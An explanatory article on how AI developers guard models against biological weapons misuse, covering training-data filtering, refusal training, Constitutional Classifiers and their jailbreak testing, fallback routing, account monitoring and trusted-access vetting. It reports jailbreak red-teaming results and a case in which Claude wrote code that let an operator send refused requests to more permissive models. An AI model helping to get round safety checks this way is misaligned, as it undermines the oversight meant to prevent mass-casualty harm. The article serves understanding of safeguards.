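# Layered company guardrails against AI-enabled biological risk, and their limits

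## How AI could add to the risk of biological attack

Company guardrails against AI-enabled biological risk are the measures AI developers take to keep their models from helping anyone make or release a biological weapon. According to The Irish Times' 2026 article *Artificial intelligence*, developers use software to detect and block suspicious queries, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also monitor how accounts behave and vet people who request advanced capabilities. A *safeguard*, or guardrail, is any one of these measures. A company's *guardrail system* is all of its safeguards, together with the rules and people that run them.

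David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same article that scientists have reached no consensus on how large the danger is, and that they and policymakers are unprepared. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the US think tank RAND, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI is advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

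### Dual use

Much of biology is *dual use*, meaning that the same facts and skills serve both healing and harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times that the same information is behind a bioweapon and an antidote or vaccine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), gives examples of both uses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity, which helped the work on vaccines and treatments. Another group used a model meant for drug discovery to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

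For a company, dual use means that a virologist and an attacker may type the same question. A company that blocks too few of these questions helps attackers, but overly strict blocking hinders virologists, of whom there are many more. Anthropic's position in August 2026 illustrates this tension. The company announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reported that Anthropic said in the same announcement that it does not offer protein design for general access in its most capable model.

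### Two routes to greater risk

AI could make a biological attack more likely by increasing the number of people able to carry one out. It could also make the worst possible attack worse by letting experts do what nobody can do now. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, linked each risk to a type of AI system. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A *biological AI tool* is a specialised model trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or genomes. Sandbrink argued that general-purpose language models would mainly make attacks possible for more people, while design tools would mainly increase the maximum harm an attack could cause. Combining the two would enable more people to cause this greater harm.

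Language models widen access because, unlike search engines, they draw many sources together, fit the explanation to a beginner, and can raise points the user did not know to ask about. This requires no advance in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry's own safety body, stresses that a model lowers the barrier even if it only reduces the expertise needed to use existing capabilities.

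The measure of this effect is *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Chan and colleagues judge that uplift is real but has so far appeared mainly in work at a computer and much less in the laboratory.

AI could also make the worst possible biological attacks more destructive, but the case for this relies more on projection than the case that AI could give more people access to biological weapons. Researchers have used biological AI tools to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory, but this is a long way from making a weapon. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to experimental proof. A novel sequence is also not necessarily dangerous. The possibility gets so much attention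 because it involves the worst potential outcomes, such as the pathogens that concerned Sandbrink, which would be more destructive than any that nature has produced.

In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, convened more than 50 experts, who worried about both routes. The group's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) calls them "diffusion" and "amplification", and concludes that no single form of control can address both.

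Sandbrink's pairing of systems with routes has become less clear-cut. AI agents, which are models that plan a task and operate other software to carry it out, can now run biological tools for a user. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND test in which agents managed the first steps of choosing and operating several such tools. Someone who could not have used a protein-design program may soon need only to describe the aim in ordinary language. Claude's protein designs also show that a general-purpose model can do work once done by specialised tools.

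### Which models can refuse

Users write to a chat model in sentences, and their wording often shows what they want. Developers train the model to recognize harmful requests from that wording and respond with a refusal or a harmless general answer.

A sequence-design tool takes in biological data, often a string of letters that stands for DNA or protein, and produces more of the same. The input does not show whether the user is designing a vaccine or planning an attack, and the tool has no way to refuse. Chan and colleagues argue that the training methods that make chat models decline harmful requests require a model that represents intent, which biological models do not. Developers therefore need safeguards that do not depend on the model's own judgement. They can leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, screen what the tool produces, or limit who may use it.

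Refusal has limits even where it is possible. Researchers have bypassed the filters on general-purpose models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these safeguards improved but imperfect. Refusal is also poorly suited to language models that write sequences. In one benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, a model's tendency to refuse poorly predicted how risky its protein sequences were.

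These safeguards all assume that the developer controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, change the safeguards and close accounts. An *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer can't enforce any of these measures once the parameters are public. Guerra's team at RAND recently evaluated several open-weight models. In an interview that RAND published, she says that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She also calls such models a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let users avoid depending on an outside company.

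Open release is common among biological AI tools. One survey counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. It rated 23% of the leading tools (about 13) as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group (eight tools) were fully open. These figures rest on few cases and on the assessors' judgement of what counts as dangerous. The survey also found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how freely people could get hold of it. A separate study of 375 biological tools, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites, found safeguards of any kind in only 3%.

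Companies that build frontier models have no authority over tools that other people publish. The Frontier Model Forum says its members cannot monitor the wider ecosystem of biological tools, though they can monitor how their own agents interact with those tools.

### From intent to release

A model's answer is a small part of an attack. Broadly, an attacker has to form the intent, gather information, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. In the RAND interview, Guerra describes technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout this process.

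An AI company has the most control over information. If it hosts the model, every request for explanation or advice passes through its systems, and the company can decline, block or record it. It can also limit some of the help a model gives with laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed. But much laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people seldom write down. Sandbrink separates several kinds. Muscle memory, such as skill with a pipette, may remain something a chat model cannot teach. Undocumented adjustments that an expert could put into words are easier to pass on, and so is know-how scattered across disciplines. Laboratory robots could eventually reduce the need for manual skill. A company can restrict what its agents do with such robots, but it cannot see who is doing laboratory work by hand.

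A company has even less influence over a user's intent. If monitoring reveals an alarming pattern in someone's requests, the company can close the account or alert the authorities. AI may also increase people's motivation to attempt an attack. Sandbrink notes that if a difficult task starts to look achievable, more groups and individuals might attempt it, and one of them might succeed.

An AI company can do little about the stages of an attack in which someone obtains materials or releases the agent, beyond refusing to advise on them. Firms that make synthetic DNA and RNA can check what a customer orders and who the customer is, a practice known as *synthesis screening*. Public-health agencies look for outbreaks and respond to them.

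### Who might attempt it

The value of a company's safeguards depends on who is trying to misuse the model. A lone novice has the most to learn from a chat model but is the least able to apply it. Chan and colleagues expect such a person to gain information and troubleshooting help but still be held back by limited expertise and the difficulty of the physical work. Someone with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers.

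A serious objection to worrying about novices at all is that few people may want to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If skill were the only thing missing, this pool of experts should have produced more attacks. The record is good evidence that few trained biologists want to cause mass harm, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else, because people can use a chat model without the years of commitment a doctorate takes. The Irish Times reports a University of Cambridge study which found that Boko Haram militants had already used several companies' chat models. The uses it lists are for propaganda, combat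 and explosives, not biology.

An organised group can pool skills, money and equipment, so it can act on information more readily than a lone actor. The case biosecurity specialists cite most is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. The cult had also tried biological weapons, but that effort failed even with a lead scientist who had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant might have helped with some of the errors that held the cult back, but grants that its failure had other causes.

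Trained experts need little teaching, but AI could help them work faster, cover more subjects and handle problems at the edges of their own field. Experts who work in legitimate laboratories are a particular problem because they already have the credentials that vetters look for.

Because states already have the most capability, AI helps them least in relative terms. Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms to an actor with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. States seem to have held back in the past partly because biological weapons are hard to use. The United States never included the ones it developed in the 1960s in its war plans because they had a short shelf life and could endanger its own troops. Sandbrink fears that better design tools would make such weapons more predictable and therefore more attractive. A chat model's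 refusals have little bearing on whether a state pursues biological weapons. Guerra says in the RAND interview that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme.

### Layered defence

Because any one safeguard can fail, companies and governments combine several, which specialists call *defence in depth*. If a person gets round a model's refusal, a *classifier*, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones, may still catch them. Someone who gets past the classifier may still fail the vetting for advanced access, and someone who has all the information must still obtain the DNA. The Federation of American Scientists groups the layers into upstream safeguards in the models themselves, midstream safeguards among suppliers such as DNA-synthesis firms, and downstream detection and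 emergency response. Participants in its roundtable considered the safeguards on models necessary but insufficient, and RAND's nine-measure strategy of August 2026 likewise spreads responsibility well beyond AI companies.

A company runs only the upstream layers, and outsiders see little of how well they perform. The company designs the safeguards, arranges most of the testing and decides what to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that test results on biological risk are published in varying detail, and that some are withheld because they are too sensitive. No one can responsibly test whether a person with an AI model could build a biological weapon. These limits have led to interest in *external verification*, in which a body that the company does not control checks its safety claims, with enough access to find them false. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty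 that bans these weapons, offers little help as a model because it has no verification protocol. What can a company achieve alone, and how would anyone else know that its safeguards work?

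## Safeguards in the model and around its use

### Training data

A company can limit a model before anyone uses it by choosing what text the model learns from. In *data filtering*, the developer runs a classifier over the training text and removes passages about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's alignment team tried this in August 2025 and found that the resulting model did worse on dangerous questions but kept its performance on harmless biology. OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe similar filtering for GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss.

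Filtering the training data adds no computation to each conversation, and a clever prompt cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. Work by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that filtering also makes a model much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. But a filter has to find a few dangerous passages in a vast amount of harmless text, and in a dual-use subject it will remove some text that vaccine researchers need. A capable model may also infer the missing facts from other biology it has learned, or find them through a web search. Because filtering happens before training, a developer who discovers a gap in the filter may have to train the model again.

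If a model has already learned dangerous material, the developer can try to remove it, which researchers call *machine unlearning*. The usual approach is to train the model further so that it gets worse at hazardous topics but not at related harmless ones. Some evidence suggests that a little more training can bring the knowledge back. That matters less for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, where outsiders cannot freely retrain it. Anthropic researchers have proposed steering dangerous knowledge into a separate set of parameters during training and then deleting those parameters, but no developer appears to have done this at large scale.

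For biological AI tools, which cannot refuse requests, the choice of training data matters even more. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects the early evidence that leaving data out works. ESM3's developers excluded viral proteins from the training data for this protein-generating model, and it then did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data for this genome model. It then performed poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. However, when some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on data of the excluded kind, its predictions improved. Anyone with an open model and the missing data could therefore undo some of the protection.

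Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling data about pathogens. Their framework sorts this data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI system could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI system |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
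| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread and how severe the disease is |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms |

BDL-0 data would stay open, and controls would tighten with each level. The lighter controls include identity checks, logs of who used which data, and limits on how much one person can download. For the most sensitive data, the proposal relies on *trusted research environments*, secure computer systems where approved scientists run their own code. The data never leave the system, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

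The framework covers newly created data, so it does little about data already public. It also assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves before it can predict dangerous traits, an assumption Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to test. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will fare. If that approach keeps improving, data in the lower levels would deserve more protection than the framework gives them. Controls could also slow the response to an epidemic, so the proposal would lift them for any pathogen causing a major ongoing outbreak.

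### Refusals

Developers train a chat model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals and rewarding the model for responding that way. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, both public, set out the principles behind this training and rule out help with biological weapons. Refusals need no second model, so they add almost nothing to running costs. Their main drawback is that the model also refuses some people who have good reasons to ask.

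Dual use makes it hard to decide what a model should refuse. A model that would not discuss general laboratory skills, for example, would be useless for much of medicine. A company has to look for topics that would greatly help an attacker but that few legitimate users need.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, has a benchmark called BioTIER that reflects its view of which biology questions models should answer, and for whom. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The highest tier covers a narrow set of topics that SecureBio thinks companies should restrict. The lowest covers harmless biology, including borderline questions, which it thinks everyone should be able to ask about. The middle tier covers potentially risky research that SecureBio would open only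 to verified researchers. Refusal training handles this tier badly because a model usually cannot confirm who is asking.

BioTIER scores a model on both the hazardous prompts it refuses and the benign ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the hazardous prompts. SecureBio ran the test repeatedly between 6 October and 5 November 2026 on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. SecureBio had earlier found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

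Refusals also fail against people who set out to get around them. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model ignore its safety training. In a test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, many based on the most effective attacks then known, and tried them on a version of Claude protected only by its own training, which stopped 14% of them. The test shows how weak refusals can be against a determined attacker, but it is a poor guide to everyday use because ordinary users rarely write such prompts.

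### Classifiers on requests and answers

Because a classifier is separate from the model it guards, a prompt that gets past one may be stopped by the other, and the company can retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

Anthropic calls its version *Constitutional Classifiers*. Staff first write a list of rules (a different document from the constitution that guides Claude) defining which content is allowed. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then helps generate many artificial requests and answers, both allowed and prohibited, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked what the user wrote and another checked what the model produced. When a new kind of attack appears, staff can revise the rules and retrain the classifiers.

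Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A more practical version cut the success rate of the 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7%, an increase that would have been larger if Anthropic had not built the classifiers from a smaller version of Claude, according to the research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

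In a public trial, people then tried to get information about chemical weapons from the improved version. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week-long trial, although in normal use it could have updated them after seeing an attack succeed.

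Further testing showed that checking requests and answers separately was a weakness, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that has not read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first replaced the two separate classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which judges each answer together with its request. This cost about 50% more to run than the earlier system.

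A two-stage design is meant to reduce the computation required. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can be oversensitive because an exchange it flags by mistake gets a second check, not an automatic refusal. In this version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. The final version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the signals inside Claude as it processes a conversation. Claude produces these signals anyway, so reading them takes very little extra computation.

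Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. They define these as attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | Starting point |
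| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | About 50% more |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier |
| Two stages with probes | 1 | 198,000 | Over 40 times less than the exchange classifier |

The drop in cost is clear, but the gain in strength is less certain because the last three rows rest on eight vulnerabilities in total, and the prizes and questions changed between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert testers outside the prize scheme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system without probes, using automated tools and considerable effort.

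Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two methods that got past the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The gap worried the researchers, since it suggests that someone could find a method that reduces the model's capability less.

The stated running costs vary. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers for biological weapons make up around 5% of the total cost of running the company's models. Amodei's figure is probably the better guide to what a company pays in practice, because the 1% is an estimate for one design on one model. OpenAI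 has said that its safety checks, most of them unrelated to biology, can together take up to 16% of computing during the launch of a new model. A company under pressure to cut prices could save a significant amount by weakening these checks.

### False alarms

Misuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless conversations. In an invented example, 100 of a billion conversations are attempts at misuse, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would stop 95 attempts at misuse but also block about a million harmless conversations, because only about one flag in 10,500 would be correct.

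Suppose a second classifier checks only the flagged conversations and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, about 90 true flags and 1,000 false ones remain, so about one flag in 12 is real. The second classifier reads only a million conversations instead of a billion, so the company can afford to use a larger and better model for it.

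The company still needs human reviewers at the end, because more than nine in ten of the remaining flags point to someone who did nothing wrong. It could not fairly ban everyone flagged, let alone report them to the police. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, the 1,090 that remain would take about 180 hours. Without the second stage, reviewing all the flags would occupy more than 80 people for a year.

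Each added stage also misses some true cases, and after two stages about ten of the original 100 have been missed. The assumption that the stages make independent errors is also optimistic. If both classifiers wrongly flag the same material, such as a virologist's routine questions, the second will correct fewer of the first one's mistakes. If it kept 10% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, reviewers would face 100,000 of them. Anthropic found in testing that its probe and its other classifiers tend to catch different things, which is a good reason to combine them, but this does not make their errors fully independent.

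Anthropic's real figures are on a similar scale. Its final system flagged 0.05% of Claude's ordinary traffic, and nearly all of that traffic is harmless. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 500,000 flags.

### Routing to a weaker model

A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company says can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, passes flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. The company calls this a *fallback*.

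Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift, and it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous biology from the rest. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay the whole release by weeks or months while staff refined the classifier. The Irish Times reported that most biology and chemistry requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

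In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests that the company considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, are still redirected, but now to Opus 5, a recent model that is weaker in biology than Fable 5.

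Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even when the question is innocent. Outside developers who build on the model have to set up the fallback themselves, or the request stops. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable 5 has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive. It advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development, which makes the model a poor fit for the scientists who have the most to gain from it.

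Routing depends on the classifier, because a dangerous request it misses goes straight to the stronger model. It also depends on the fallback model being weak enough. Opus 5 has similar safeguards but does not pass biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that this is because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. But it also says Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8. As fallback models improve, companies will have to keep checking whether they are still safe to fall back on.

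### Monitoring, review and bans

A classifier judges a single conversation, but an attacker may spread a project over many conversations that each look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes groups that did this while using Claude to develop software for conventional weapons. To find such projects, companies also monitor accounts over time. Investigators can compare what someone asked in different weeks, check where the person connected from and which institution the work mentions, and look for links between accounts. The company can then close accounts, alert the authorities and warn other AI companies.

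This work takes staff time and reduces users' privacy. It is also limited by some business customers' *zero data retention* agreements, under which the provider does not keep their conversations, so investigators have little to review. Resellers cause a similar problem because they buy access and sell it to others, so one account hides many people the provider does not know.

AI companies routinely close accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation and do not show how many bans concerned biology. The eightfold rise also does not necessarily mean that misuse rose eightfold, since better detection or one operator opening accounts in bulk would also increase the number of bans.

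### Five cases of possible biological misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no other private company had published this kind of evidence about its own platform. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, and it did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

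The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work was *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to add or strengthen a property, on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. They banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that had provided access, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. The platform then began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the operator had described the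 task as fixing excessive refusals. Claude also continued to help edit papers from the chikungunya project.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The project appeared to be at a very early stage, but its plans involved viruses that might have become more capable of causing a pandemic. All the conversations took place on two of Anthropic's weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had introduced stricter weapons safeguards with a more powerful model, Claude Opus 4, in what it called a precautionary decision. The company believes its classifiers kept the researcher away from the better models and judges that Claude provided mainly clerical help. Even so, the researcher used the less protected models for weeks.

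In the third case, a reseller gave more than a dozen customers access to Claude. One of them used Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone trying to preserve or strengthen one.

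The last two cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from countries it does not serve. Its biology classifier had let most of the work through, as the company intended, because it was designed to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can separate good from bad intent in work this specialised, and that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users, an approach called trusted access.

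Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, states as fact what Anthropic had left open. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called for limiting such capable tools to trusted researchers. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that people should ask what the AI could and could not help each user do, rather than react with alarm or reassurance.

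Anthropic only partly answers that question. It estimates the uplift for the bird flu researcher, but for the other cases it mostly describes the tasks Claude performed, not how much harder they would have been without it. Outsiders can't easily check the cases because the identifying details are missing. It is also unclear how many similar projects Anthropic has missed. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

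## Customer vetting, release decisions and escalation

AI companies have begun to vet the customers of their strongest biological models as well as the requests those customers make. Someone reviewing an application for access can look at the applicant's employer, research plan and laboratory rules, which a classifier may not have because it works only from the conversation.

### Trusted access

Only approved organisations can use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life scientists. The company launched it for US business customers in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

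Organisations, rather than individual scientists, apply for access. OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, requires an organisation to show that its research is legitimate and has a clear public benefit. The organisation also needs a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. Whoever submits the form shows a government ID, and OpenAI checks that the business is genuine. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, one laboratory's approval does not cover a university's other laboratories merely because their staff have university email addresses.

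OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it released to approved users in June 2026, not to refuse sophisticated questions about biology, although the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes trusted access as the primary safeguard. The model runs without the real-time monitors that block unsafe answers on OpenAI's flagship models. Much of the benefit to vetted customers is that the model will answer their questions, since it does not know far more than OpenAI's general-purpose models. It scored 63.2% on a test based on real laboratory procedures, against 55.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer, does better on some of the tests of dangerous capability.

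OpenAI has two customer tiers, Research and Discovery. Research covers work at the frontier of biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and its customers use the older Rosalind 5.5 with extra safeguards. OpenAI also monitors Discovery customers more strictly. Organisations that pass the harder review for Research therefore get the stronger model and lighter monitoring, which makes any mistake in that review more serious.

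After approving a customer, OpenAI looks for activity that does not fit the approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers, patterns across an account or organisation, and information from the customer. Specialists review some high-risk activity. OpenAI can ask for an explanation, or narrow or revoke the customer's access. Customers must remove users who no longer need the model.

A separate programme covers biology research on OpenAI's general models. Its contract, set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, limits customers to the uses in their approved application and requires them to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

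The company also wants defenders to benefit from these models early. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that pays for teams to use GPT-Rosalind on problems such as outbreak detection and epidemic modelling. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen DNA orders. Selected US government and allied partners get access through a parallel route, and OpenAI has extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Applicants to the sponsored programme use OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* form to describe their team, project, security controls and plans for responsible use.

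Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had also set up a programme with the US government for the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, and that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

### Managed access to biological AI tools

Biological AI tools need a different scheme, because many pose little risk and many of their developers have no staff to vet users. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose one for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Their scheme matches the checks on a user to the tool's risk and to how much of the tool the user receives.

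Once users download a tool in full, its developer can no longer control it, as with any open-weight model. With an *application programming interface* (API), users send inputs to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The framework allows lighter checks for API access because the developer can watch for unusual use.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
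|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in the laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

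The checks build on each other. To identify a legitimate user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer adds a stronger identity check, such as a video call, and looks for some connection to the scientific community, such as publications. To verify a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents or institutional oversight, or calls a colleague who knows the plans.

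Developers assign the risk level themselves. They consider how someone could misuse the tool, then whether it relies on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. Their framework is also voluntary, and it conflicts with journal and funder rules that require scientists to release data and tools openly. A developer who later realises that a tool belongs at a higher level cannot recall copies already downloaded.

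### What vetting misses and whom it shuts out

Vetting can keep out a stranger who gives a false company name, but it does much less against insiders, whose credentials are genuine. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial. A person in his position would probably pass the checks that NTI proposes for the highest-risk tools.

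OpenAI's contract tries to deal with insiders by having the customer confirm that it has measures such as regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and powerful roles split between different people. These measures may catch a scientist who acts against an employer's wishes, but they offer no protection if the employer wants the weapon. One of the projects that Anthropic described in September 2026 was at a military institute, and its own managers could have vouched for it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

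Andy Weber, the former Pentagon official who wants only trusted researchers to have such tools, told The New York Times that companies must deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. A rule based on country is easier to apply than a judgement about intent, but it shuts out many harmless scientists, and determined users can evade it, as they did in Anthropic's chikungunya case.

The same checks can exclude legitimate laboratories. A drug company already has compliance staff, but a laboratory of five may have too few people to divide the powerful roles. OpenAI also requires most customers to cover its costs if someone else brings a claim over use that breaks the terms. Its plan for academic laboratories accepts only US universities and does not include the API. Teams whose biodefence proposals are rejected get no detailed feedback, so they may not learn of a problem they could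 have fixed.

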